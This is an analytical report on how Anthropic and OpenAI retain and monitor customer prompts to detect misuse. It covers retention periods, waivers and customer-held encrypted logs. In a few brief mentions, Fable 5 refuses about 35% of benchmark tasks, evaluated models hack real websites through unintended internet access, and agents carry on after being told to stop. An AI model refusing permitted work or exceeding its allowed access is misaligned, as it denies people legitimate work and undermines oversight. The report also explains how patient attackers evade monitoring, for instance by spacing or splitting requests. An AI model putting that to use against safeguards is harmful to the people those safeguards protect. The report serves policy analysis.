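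Best-of-N jailbreaking gives only limited support to the case for full storage, because the flagged attempts alone could reveal the attack. Full storage would add the attempt that got past the classifier and the model's answer. An investigator would want both to learn whether the attacker obtained anything dangerous, but Anthropic wouldn't need them to notice the attack. Storage would help detection more if the model itself refused the attempts and no classifier flagged them.

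Spying is a better example, because every request in a campaign might look ordinary and get a low score. An analyst can go back to the text with a new question, whereas a score reflects only what the classifier was built to detect at the time. A reviewer who sees twenty requests about one company's network also needs to know whether they come from an intruder or from the company's own security team. The reviewer may be able to tell from the wording of the requests, but probably not from their scores.

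A provider could keep records that hold more than a score but less than the full text, such as the anonymised fragments Google makes from logs of one Gemini model. To show that only full text is enough, Anthropic would have to compare it with records of this kind. It could take campaigns it has identified in traffic from customers who already accept storage, hide the text from its detection systems, and count how many campaigns the systems still find. Neither the June page nor the September announcement reports such a result.

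### Whether Anthropic must hold them

In June, Anthropic wrote that detecting misuse requires keeping prompts and answers so that its systems can analyse them together. It didn't explain why Anthropic had to keep them, and the arrangements soon moved away from that, starting with AWS, which now stores and reviews the text itself.

In a September announcement, Anthropic restated the need to store data and introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers can hold the records in their own cloud accounts. The system entered public beta in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Anthropic still wants software to search a period of past traffic, but it no longer insists on storing that traffic itself or having its own employees read it.

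An opponent could take this as an admission that the June rule required too much. Anthropic could fairly answer that the alternative didn't exist in June, and that releasing a more capable model without any such records would have been riskier. That answer justifies the rule as a temporary measure, but not for customers who can use the alternative once it works and detects misuse about as well.

### Why 30 days

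PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* relayed a report that Anthropic would let companies store the records on their own cloud infrastructure but still require them to keep the data for 30 days. Anthropic's September announcement says only that effective detection needs data for "a meaningful period of time". Thirty days was already Anthropic's standard period for business customers, so it may simply have extended that period to the customers who had been exempt.

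How much a retention period helps depends on how quickly attackers work. Suppose a detection system must see five related requests to recognise a pattern, and an attacker spaces them evenly, so the first and last are four intervals apart. If the provider keeps records for 30 days, the system has all five only if the interval is seven and a half days or less, so an attacker who waits eight days between requests avoids detection. If the provider keeps records for seven days, waiting two days is enough. A longer period forces a careful attacker to go more slowly, but no fixed period stops a patient one unless the provider flags an early request and keeps it for longer.

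Real campaigns may involve thousands of requests rather than five, so a week of records could contain plenty of evidence, and another 23 days might add little to the chance of noticing the campaign. To choose between seven, 30 and 90 days, it would help to know how long past campaigns lasted and how soon records kept for each period would have revealed them. Anthropic doesn't give these figures in the June page or the September announcement.

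The Risk Report contains some indirect evidence that favours a longer retention period. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The Next Web reported the scale in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the recording of their flags, so Anthropic had no scores to review. It did have transcripts, which it searched with a newer Claude model. The search flagged 62 that weren't part of authorised testing, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them.

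If Anthropic had been deleting those transcripts after 30 days, it could have searched only about the last month of an eleven-month failure, or roughly 12 million of 133 million exchanges if the contractors' use was steady. The June rule didn't govern this data because these were Anthropic's own contractors rather than business customers. Still, the episode is a good argument for storing text, though not for thinking that 30 days is enough. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic was less worried because it thinks serious help with a biological weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks. A project of that length might fit within a 30-day record, but it could well run longer.

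Stored records are also of little use if nobody searches them for the right thing. Mowshowitz points out that in an Anthropic evaluation, the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs.

### Evidence from the models under the rule

Anthropic has published little evidence that the rule has helped it detect misuse. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, for which Anthropic still offers ZDR. Anthropic reports finding no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

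Fable 5 had been available for less than three months by the end of that period, and a precaution against rare, severe attacks could easily go that long without finding one. Attackers may also have switched to other models because of the safeguards. Still, the misuse Anthropic has documented comes from models where approved customers can opt out of storage. If stored text was essential to finding those operations, Anthropic has a reason to reconsider ZDR on the older models too. Otherwise, the case for requiring storage on the newer models depends more on how much worse an undetected attack with them would be.

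## The case that opting out costs little, or is worth its cost

People who defend exemptions from abuse monitoring often claim both that the provider loses little ability to detect misuse and that customers' need for confidentiality justifies whatever it does lose. These claims require different evidence. For example, a court order that exposes a company's prompts is a good reason to want them deleted, but it doesn't make them less useful for detecting espionage.

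### Why the loss may be small

A provider that grants an exemption still runs its classifiers on every request, knows who pays for the account and can close it. It misses only misuse that gets past those checks but that it would have found in stored text. The amount depends on how much serious misuse comes from exempt customers, how much of that misuse is visible only in stored text, and how much of that the provider would have noticed.

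Exemptions from monitoring can have a very small effect on how much misuse a provider detects, because the effect is the product of three fractions. Suppose exempt customers account for 5% of serious misuse, a fifth of that is visible only in stored text, and the provider would have noticed half of that fifth. The exemptions then cause the provider to miss an extra 0.5% of all serious misuse. These figures are invented, and the providers' descriptions of their exemptions contain no real ones.

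Still, there are reasons to expect exempt customers to account for a small share of misuse. Most exemptions require an application and a contract, so a fraudster who wants to avoid attention would do better to open an ordinary account. Many exempt companies also monitor their own staff. If a bank employee asks a model for malware, the bank's security team may notice, and because it knows the employee's job, it can better judge whether the request is legitimate.

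This calculation counts incidents but doesn't weight them by severity. If the most patient spies were behind the missing 0.5%, those incidents could do more harm than thousands of crude frauds. The missing share could also grow as more banks and hospitals start using the models. Vetting also does little to stop people who use stolen logins.

The claim is therefore most plausible for a company that uses a less capable model internally and monitors its own staff, and much less plausible for one whose public product passes strangers' prompts to a frontier model.

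### What a stored log exposes

Court orders are the best-documented danger of keeping prompts. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve user data in a copyright case over the company's use of New York Times articles. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), by the law firm Duane Morris, treats the rulings as a sign of how courts are likely to handle AI data.

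The order covered consumer ChatGPT, the Team plan for small businesses, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It included chats that users had deleted and API content that OpenAI would normally remove within 30 days. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers using ZDR because the company had never stored their prompts or answers.

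According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025), a second judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September, but in late October it still held some user data from April to September. If a company sent prompts in April 2025 and expected OpenAI to delete them in May, OpenAI may still have had copies in October because of a lawsuit the company had no part in.

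At a hearing on 27 May, the court clarified that the order also did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, even though OpenAI stores those conversations for as long as each customer's administrators choose. Unlike ZDR customers, who had nothing at OpenAI to preserve, Enterprise customers had to wait for a judge to exclude them.

Preserving data is also different from disclosing it. OpenAI said it kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. A court later ordered OpenAI to disclose 20 million user conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI resisted on privacy grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

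Police and governments can ask for stored text too. Anthropic says the requests it receives may seek the content of conversations as well as account records. If it has stored none of a customer's text, it can hand over only the account records.

ZDR removes an extra copy of the bank's text that the provider would otherwise control. This protects the bank from disputes that involve only the provider, and means that anyone who wants the text has to demand it from the bank, whose lawyers can contest the demand. The bank still has some legal exposure, because an opponent can demand whatever the bank keeps in its own systems, and banks keep a great deal.

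The evidence on theft is thinner. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that an attacker can compromise any data kept on a server, but gives no example of anyone stealing an abuse-monitoring log. Such a log would attract thieves because it could hold many companies' confidential work. Deleting text after 30 days limits how much a thief can take at once, though providers may keep flagged text for much longer.

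Some customers also worry that the provider's own staff could read their text, especially if the provider is a competitor. Anthropic's access controls reduce this risk, but a customer has to trust that they work, whereas nobody can read text that the provider has deleted.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets a company use an outside supplier to store personal data if the company has a lawful basis and a suitable contract, and if the supplier keeps the data no longer than necessary. Thirty days of storage for security could meet those conditions in many cases. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore made too general a claim about the GDPR in reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR.

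Contracts may be the more common obstacle. A software company that has promised its clients that no AI provider will store their data would break that promise by accepting retention, even if the law allowed it. An assessment by the analyst firm Forrester, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, notes that Anthropic's June rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Some customers had presumably relied on those agreements when making promises to their own clients.

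Confidentiality is a serious reason for an exemption, but it doesn't become a stronger one as models improve. A patient's medical record is equally private whether a hospital sends it to an old model or a new one, but an undetected attack can do more damage if the attacker uses the new one. So someone could consistently support zero data retention for older Claude models and oppose it for Claude Fable.

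### How customers responded to the June rule

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 almost immediately. On 10 June 2026, Babu of Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the retention terms over concerns about customer data and confidential information. The Verge relied on unnamed sources, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

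The restriction was narrower than some headlines implied. According to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, it applied to the model menu in the internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Employees could still choose other Claude models there because those ran under ZDR.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had begun offering Fable 5 to its customers the day before, with a notice that the model required data retention (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft was willing to sell access on terms that its lawyers hadn't yet approved for its own secrets. These positions may be consistent, since each customer can decide what to send, but the contrast suggests that Microsoft objected to storing particular material rather than to the rule as a whole.

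Microsoft also had commercial reasons to steer staff away from Claude. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* mentions a worry that flagged data could reach a rival company. It adds that Microsoft was already ending its employees' licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a decision it describes as not directly related.

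The ARC Prize Foundation's reason for refusing to run its verified tests on Fable 5 is easier to check. Its tests measure whether a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles, so a leaked question is no longer useful. The foundation's published testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires a ZDR agreement with every provider whose models it tests. The foundation admits that some questions may leak anyway, which is partly why it releases a new version of the test about once a year.

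In this case, the rule probably did more harm than good. A known non-profit sending puzzles to a model is unlikely to misuse it, and the non-profit's refusal to test under the rule left the public without an independent measurement of one of the most capable models available. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the foundation would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. An exemption for testers like this one would have weakened misuse detection very little.

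Regulated firms mostly objected through negotiation. In announcing a new product, Anthropic said many customers, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult" to use models with data retention, although they generally understood its security value. One unnamed customer in the announcement said having control of the storage would let it use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before. Anthropic selected these comments to promote the product, but it also admitted that its own rule had kept customers away.

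The DeepLearning.AI article says "many businesses" declined to use Fable 5, but gives no number and names only the ARC Prize Foundation.

### Whether strict rules push customers elsewhere

A strict rule could backfire if customers who reject it move to models with weaker monitoring. During OpenAI's court case in 2025, the programmer Simon Willison predicted the first part of this, that paying API customers might switch to providers whose retention policies the court order didn't affect. In August 2026, the security blogger who reviewed *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* predicted that highly regulated firms would start leaving Anthropic.

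How much monitoring a move would cost depends on where the customer goes.

| New choice | Provider monitoring that remains | Evidence of customers choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude model that isn't covered, with ZDR | Real-time checks, and storage of flagged text | Microsoft staff could still use these models; the ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 5 |
| Another provider's frontier model with ZDR | That provider's real-time checks | Predictions and competitors' marketing |
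| A model the company runs itself | None, unless the company adds its own | Advice from a company that sells specialised AI |

The clearest case is the ARC Prize Foundation's test of Opus 5. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 90.4% on the semi-private questions of its second puzzle test. Opus 5 isn't a covered model, so Anthropic's rule didn't stop the foundation from having the zero data retention (ZDR) agreement it requires.

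Moving from Fable to a less capable Claude model to keep zero data retention (ZDR) isn't obviously bad for safety. Anthropic gets less text to examine, but an attacker who takes over the account also gets a weaker model. Anthropic chose to leave ZDR available on the less capable models, so it presumably expected some customers to switch.

If a bank moves from Anthropic to a competitor's frontier model with zero data retention (ZDR), it still uses a powerful model with real-time checks and no stored text, roughly as it would have if Anthropic had exempted it from the retention rule. Anthropic loses the customer without improving detection. Detection gets worse than under an exemption only if the competitor's checks are weaker or the bank moves to a model that no provider monitors.

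In *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, Willing (2026) quoted Ashish Nagar, chief executive of the customer-service AI company LevelAI, recommending that businesses build their own models or work with partners that have them. Nagar's company stands to benefit from that advice. But a business that followed it wouldn't necessarily create much danger, because a narrow model for answering customer complaints would be of little use to a hacker.

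Even sales figures might not show how many customers left over retention, because a company could have had other reasons to stay with an older model the summer Fable 5 launched. Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June, three days after launch, because of a US export-control order, and GitHub suspended access the same day. Some users also had trouble with the model's safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks.

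### The September waiver

In early September 2026, Anthropic began letting eligible customers use Fable with ZDR, less than three weeks after calling retention "essential" in its Risk Report. It announced the waiver with Claude Fable 5.1 and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). EFS wasn't ready yet, so neither Anthropic nor the customer had to keep records for Anthropic's software to search.

Real-time checks continue under the waiver. Anthropic limits the waiver to internal applications and certain products built on Claude, and can withdraw it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the waiver lasts until each customer's turn to receive EFS, although AWS set an end date of 31 December for customers on its platforms.

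Organisations can request the waiver through a form, but Anthropic doesn't give the eligibility criteria on its page about covered models. The waiver doesn't extend to the Mythos models, though the title of Willing's September article suggests it does. Anthropic extended it to Fable 5.2 after that model's November release.

The waiver's conditions fit the view that the loss is tolerable for vetted customers. Limiting the waiver to internal use excludes most of the public, and Anthropic kept Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, under the full rule. Anthropic had also reported no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos through August, so it may have considered a few months without records a modest risk. Its decision carries some weight because it knows far more than outsiders about how often it catches misuse through stored text.

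There is also good evidence of commercial pressure. OpenAI had previewed its own system on 19 August and promised to keep offering ZDR. News of Anthropic's change came out the next day. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called OpenAI's move a "competitive wedge". Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public. It presented the September changes as a response to customer feedback on price, retention and safeguards. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described zero retention and price together as the big win for customers.

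A source told Sophia, also writing for Reuters, that Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was simply copying OpenAI. That work explains why Anthropic had EFS to announce, but not why it let customers go without stored records before EFS was ready, when it could have kept the June rule for a few more months.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Anthropic may have thought the added risk was small and also wanted the business, and its real-time checks still covered customers who stayed on Claude. But the conditions do little about stolen logins, because a thief can use a bank's internal application as easily as an employee can. Anthropic itself considers stolen logins hard to spot without watching traffic, so it knowingly accepted this weakness, at least for a few months.

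That suggests "essential" is too strong, but not that a permanent exemption would be safe. A lack of reported incidents by December would be weak evidence that the waiver had done little harm. If an attack on an exempt account shows up only across many requests, Anthropic has no text to search for it and may learn of it only if the customer or a victim comes forward.

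## The case that detection does not require the provider to hold the data

Anthropic can't search past text from customers it has exempted under the waiver, but it intends to make such searches possible with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Under EFS, a customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account while automated systems search them for misuse. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) follows the same principle. If these systems work, a bank can keep custody of its clients' records and an AI company can still detect an attack that unfolds over several weeks.

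### Why software can search text that staff can't read

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some serious misuse is visible only across interactions. OpenAI mentions people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, coordinate several accounts, or pass off a threat as routine research, as well as AI agents that carry on after someone tells them to stop. The instruction to stop and the agent's next action may each look harmless, so a monitoring system has to analyze both in order.

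Somebody therefore has to keep a record, a point that Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes about PSP in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). But the AI company's staff don't necessarily have to be able to read it, and the company doesn't have to own the disk it's stored on. Even at providers that store everything, software does most of the searching, because no team of people could read that many conversations.

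Because PSP and EFS keep text, they have the same advantages over derived scores as ordinary logging, at least for text that is still stored. But the provider's own employees can no longer read a suspicious conversation and decide what it means.

A customer who wants no copy to exist anywhere gets less from these systems than the name "zero data retention" (ZDR) suggests. With PSP, a law firm could have up to 30 days of encrypted prompts in its own storage, and a court might order it to produce them. Gogia says ZDR moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer rather than removing it.

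### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI began offering PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September 2026, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective that draws on OpenAI's setup guide. PSP doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to them.

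For a customer with ZDR, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A request arrives, and OpenAI's real-time checks examine it as they would under ordinary ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers the request for further analysis, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer.
3. The system writes this record to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with a 30-day expiry. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
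4. Automated software analyses related interactions together, looking for a pattern of misuse.
5. If the software finds one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.
6. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems, and can choose to send OpenAI some of the text to support an appeal.

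Convective says that when customers turn on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. Presumably the software then needs both keys, so customers could block its access by withdrawing theirs. If they leave this option off, their protection depends more on their control of the storage and on OpenAI's rules about who may use the remaining key.

OpenAI doesn't say in its preview which machines carry out the analysis. The software has to decrypt the text somewhere to read it, and OpenAI promises only that its personnel have no access. OpenAI could keep that promise and still have its own servers briefly process readable text, as they already must whenever a model answers a prompt.

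The store is also less complete than OpenAI's ordinary 30-day log. It contains only the requests that a classifier referred and a sample of the rest, so it is weakest against the attacks that PSP is meant to catch, in which each request looks innocent. In Aleah Houze's example of two ordinary-looking questions from separate conversations, the store would contain both questions only one time in a hundred if no classifier referred either one and the system independently sampled one request in ten.

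At the same rate, a longer campaign of 200 innocent-looking requests would leave about 20 records, which might be plenty. These figures are invented, since Convective doesn't give a sampling rate. OpenAI could also reduce the problem by sampling whole sessions, or by having its classifiers select slightly odd requests for storage, even when the signs of misuse are too weak to justify blocking them.

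### When OpenAI stores the encrypted text

In its August preview, OpenAI also mentioned a planned option under which it would hold the encrypted text itself and the customer would control the keys. By late November, it was describing a setting called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off". This appears to be the same option, but the two descriptions differ in ways that matter to a cautious customer.

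OpenAI can impose Private Retention by written notice, but ZDR with PSP requires the customer to set up its own storage and meet further technical requirements.

OpenAI also doesn't say in this later description that the customer holds the keys. To carry out any human review that the law requires, OpenAI must either have some way to decrypt the logs or depend on the customer to unlock them. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix A of its technical white paper on PSP for more about this setting.

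Private Retention helps detection because the records are on OpenAI's infrastructure, where the customer can't delete them. But keeping them there also brings back some of the confidentiality risk that ZDR avoids. A court could order OpenAI to preserve the logs, as one did with ordinary API logs in 2025, and encryption would protect the customer only as long as nobody could compel the use of the keys.

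Private Retention is also available for only three OpenAI interfaces that generate text or decisions, and not for image generation, live voice or uploaded files. A customer that switches to Private Retention because OpenAI has withdrawn ZDR may therefore also have to change how it uses the model.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta in late November. Unlike PSP, which OpenAI describes mainly as one process, EFS is a set of three controls that a customer can turn on separately: storage in the customer's own account, customer-managed keys, and fully automated review. Whether Anthropic's reviewers may still look at an EFS customer's text therefore depends on which controls the customer has turned on.

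Anthropic offers zero retention with EFS under the name EFS ZDR. Anthropic calls the material for monitoring Sealed Safety Data and says in its documentation that this material goes to the customer's own storage. It is presumably mainly encrypted prompts and answers, since the automated systems analyse those. In Anthropic's tables for EFS ZDR, "Not stored" means only that Anthropic doesn't store the data.

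The customer provides the storage, decides who may open it and sets up a log of each access. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud company bills for storing, writing and reading the data, and for data leaving the account ("egress"). The mention of egress suggests that, at least in some deployments, text leaves the customer's account for analysis.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies of the text once it reaches the customer's storage. They must hold it at least briefly before then.

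Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic, so the oldest requests drop out as new ones arrive. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen logins, among other things. Anthropic doesn't give the window's length in its announcement. It also doesn't mention sampling, so EFS may preserve a fuller record than PSP. That would make EFS better at connecting requests that each look harmless.

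When the software finds a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect the case from its own storage or through an API and feed it into the system it uses for other security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so an analyst who wants to know what somebody asked has to find the conversation in the customer's records.

The beta covers Anthropic's own platform (including the version sold through AWS), Amazon Bedrock, and Claude on Google Cloud. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft Foundry support is still to come. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. Wells Fargo's description of EFS, in which the bank keeps the logs and Anthropic runs the detection, therefore doesn't apply to every customer. A bank on Bedrock would rely on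 Amazon to run the software properly.

### What customers lose under EFS

Anthropic says the controls don't change how its models behave, what they cost or how many requests a customer can send. They do take away some features:

- Anthropic refuses new batches, which are groups of requests that a customer submits for later processing.
- Anthropic's service for running AI agents, Claude Managed Agents, doesn't run sessions.
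- A customer that uses its own encryption key can't use structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format, with covered models such as Claude Fable.
- Anthropic blocks some requests that use message threads, a feature that temporarily holds a conversation on its servers.

Refusing batches closes one of the gaps in Legacy ZDR, but uploaded files and code containers still follow their own storage rules.

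The loss of Managed Agents may matter most, because long tasks by AI agents are one of the main reasons to look across many requests. A company that wants both EFS ZDR and agents has to run the agents some other way, for example by writing its own program that calls Claude. Monitoring would still cover the requests to the model, but not necessarily what the program did between them.

### What the provider learns when an alert fires

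The two companies describe storage similarly but differ on what they say they receive when the software finds something. The table omits the exception for images of suspected child abuse.

| | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP | EFS ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Customer | OpenAI | Customer |
| Which requests the store contains | Those a classifier refers, and a sample | Flagged requests, and a sample | Prompts and answers, with no mention of sampling |
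| What the customer receives | Full alert | Full alert | Safety Case without prompts or answers |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity | Category and severity | Not clearly stated |
| Whether the provider's staff can read the text | No | Only if the law requires it | No, though the exception for flagged text is unclear |

Each signal gives OpenAI a little information. A signal labelled "cyberattack, high severity" doesn't show whether the customer was breaking into a network or testing its own defences, but OpenAI can still contact the customer, count how often such signals recur, and notice if the same category suddenly appears at several companies.

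Anthropic emphasises that flags go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". It doesn't say in the September announcement whether it also receives a copy of each flag, or even just the category. It probably learns something on its own platform, since customers can fetch Safety Cases through an API and are still bound by Anthropic's usage policy. On Bedrock, where AWS runs the safeguards and keeps the data, Anthropic may learn nothing unless AWS shares it.

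An alert that goes only to the customer may be enough to stop a thief with a stolen login, but not a customer that is itself misusing the model. OpenAI's arrangement at least lets OpenAI suspend an account whose owner ignores a series of severe alerts.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged text covers EFS ZDR. The exception appears under a heading about retention "regardless of arrangement", and EFS ZDR is one of the arrangements on the same page, so it seems to be covered. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic keeps no copies after the transfer and that its staff can't review the text.

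Anthropic may have written the passage for Legacy ZDR and not revised it, or it may keep text that its real-time checks flag before the transfer. If the exception does apply, Anthropic would hold readable text in the cases where it most needs it. That would help detection, but Wells Fargo appears to expect something different. A customer should ask Anthropic to state in the contract whether the exception applies.

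A week before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. That was a fair description of Anthropic's June rule. With EFS, Anthropic has mostly adopted OpenAI's position that the customer should hold the case, and it may have gone further than OpenAI by letting the customer hold the alert too.

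### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Encryption usually protects text while it is stored or sent over a network. To analyse the text, software has to decrypt it in a computer's memory, where anyone who controls the machine could copy it. Even if staff don't have the keys, they may control the software that uses them, so an engineer could, in principle, change the program to send out the conversation along with the alert.

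Confidential computing protects data during analysis. The processor runs the program in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment and keeps that area's memory encrypted. This aims to keep data from the provider even if the provider has full administrative control of the server, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post names Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as systems already built this way.

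The customer also needs to know which program is running in the protected area. Remote attestation provides that proof:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Any change to the program changes the fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that ultimately depends on the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the customer has approved.
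4. If they match, the customer's computer releases the key that decrypts the text. Otherwise the program can't read anything.

A bank could use this to approve a monitoring program that can output a category and a severity but never a sentence from a prompt. The bank would no longer have to trust every engineer at the AI company, though it would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checked the program.

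OpenAI doesn't mention either technique in its preview of PSP, and Anthropic doesn't in its announcement of EFS. In confidential computing, to "seal" data means to encrypt it so that only a particular protected program can open it. Anthropic's term Sealed Safety Data could use the word in that sense, but "sealed" could just as easily mean only that the data is encrypted.

Sai Deep Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds infrastructure for protecting private data. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, he argued that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to users' data. In his view, they offer guarantees that outsiders can audit, which a company's policy alone can't. He also called the subject an open area of exploration and asked for help in setting standards, which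 suggests that OpenAI doesn't consider the work finished.

Customer-managed keys provide weaker evidence than attestation. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that the customer creates the key in its own cloud account and can replace it, audit its use or remove Anthropic's access. Anthropic says every operation it performs with the key appears in the customer's audit logs. The customer can therefore see when Anthropic's systems used the key, but can't tell from the logs what they did with the text afterwards.

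Gogia considers PSP's design entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation, and thinks the difficulty is verification. That seems right for both systems. A customer can check where the records are and when somebody uses its key, but without attestation or an outside audit it has to rely on the provider's account of what the software does.

### How these systems could miss misuse

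Records held by the customer can go missing. Convective notes that a customer using PSP must set its storage to keep records for the full 30 days, which implies the customer can delete them sooner. It might do so to hide something, but a badly written deletion rule or a failed payment to the cloud company would also erase them.

With its index, OpenAI should be able to tell that a record has disappeared, but not what it contained. OpenAI could treat repeated gaps as a warning sign, or refuse to serve a customer whose storage isn't working. Neither company describes such a response in its system's announcement. A thief with a stolen API key probably couldn't delete records without access to the customer's cloud storage too, but an administrator who misuses the model might have both.

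Withdrawing a key has a similar effect without deleting anything. Customer-managed keys are meant to let customers shut out the provider, and a bank may have a good reason to do so, such as a suspected break-in at the provider. But while the key is withdrawn, the provider's software can't search the customer's past requests.

Separate storage can also hide connections between customers. Suppose a thief steals logins from two banks and sends half of an attack through each bank's account. Under ordinary logging, the provider could compare the requests from both accounts and see that they belong to the same attack. Under PSP or EFS, each bank's store contains half the evidence, and the banks hold different keys. Unless the software can open both stores and analyse them together, it has to detect the attack from only one half.

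Both companies want to catch misuse spread across accounts, and they could do so for several accounts within one bank. Neither says whether its system can compare different customers' text, and some customers would probably object to such comparisons.

Products built on the models also make it harder to link one person's activity. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, said in Anthropic's announcement that under EFS its customers' data and identities "never leave our side". If Anthropic doesn't know which of Cognition's users sent a request, it can't tell whether that person has also used Claude through another product.

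The provider could pass limited clues between stores, such as scrambled network addresses or fingerprints of unusual phrases. This would give it some ability to connect attacks but would reveal a little about each customer's traffic. Alerts could also help if each half of a split attack triggers one. If neither half does, the provider can compare only account metadata.

Updating the software is a different problem, which Tetali lists as unsolved. Attackers change their methods, so the provider has to update its classifiers, perhaps at short notice, and every update changes the fingerprint used in attestation. If the bank has to approve each version before releasing its key, detection may stop or fall behind while the bank's security team reviews the update. If the bank approves updates automatically, a faulty or malicious one could expose the bank's text.

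The bank may not be able to judge an update anyway. A provider has good reason to keep its classifiers secret, because attackers could use the details to design requests that avoid them. But then the bank would be approving the fingerprint of a program it can't inspect. An independent auditor could examine the program in private and vouch for each version, though this would add some delay and one more organisation to trust.

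Disputed alerts are harder to resolve when the provider doesn't have the text of the conversation. Suppose OpenAI receives a high-severity cyber signal about a security firm, and the firm replies that it was testing a client's network with permission. OpenAI can accept the explanation, restrict the account, or ask for the conversation. But a promise to its client may prevent the firm from sharing the conversation even if its explanation is true, and a firm that is lying can choose which parts to send.

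Anthropic acknowledges that a person who reviews a flag adds value "by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". Under fully automated review, that person works for the customer. Even if the customer's reviewers do the job well, the provider must decide with less evidence than Microsoft's or Anthropic's reviewers have under ordinary logging.

In severe cases, OpenAI can work around this by moving the customer to Safety Retention, but its staff can then read only text flagged after OpenAI has given notice.

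The provider also learns less from its mistakes. A provider that keeps a full log can have people read a sample of unflagged conversations and count the attacks that its classifiers missed. Nobody at the provider can do this under PSP or EFS. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also doesn't use the EFS data to train its classifiers. That protects customers, but the provider might not get better at detecting a new trick used only against banks unless a bank chooses to report it.

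### Missing detection rates

OpenAI gives no detection rate for PSP in its preview or its description of data controls, and Anthropic gives none for EFS in its announcement or retention documentation. Neither company reports in these documents how many false alarms its system raised in tests, or how its detection and false-alarm rates compare with those of ordinary 30-day logging. The bankers and software companies that Anthropic quotes can judge whether EFS meets their rules on custody, but they aren't in a position to know how much misuse it catches.

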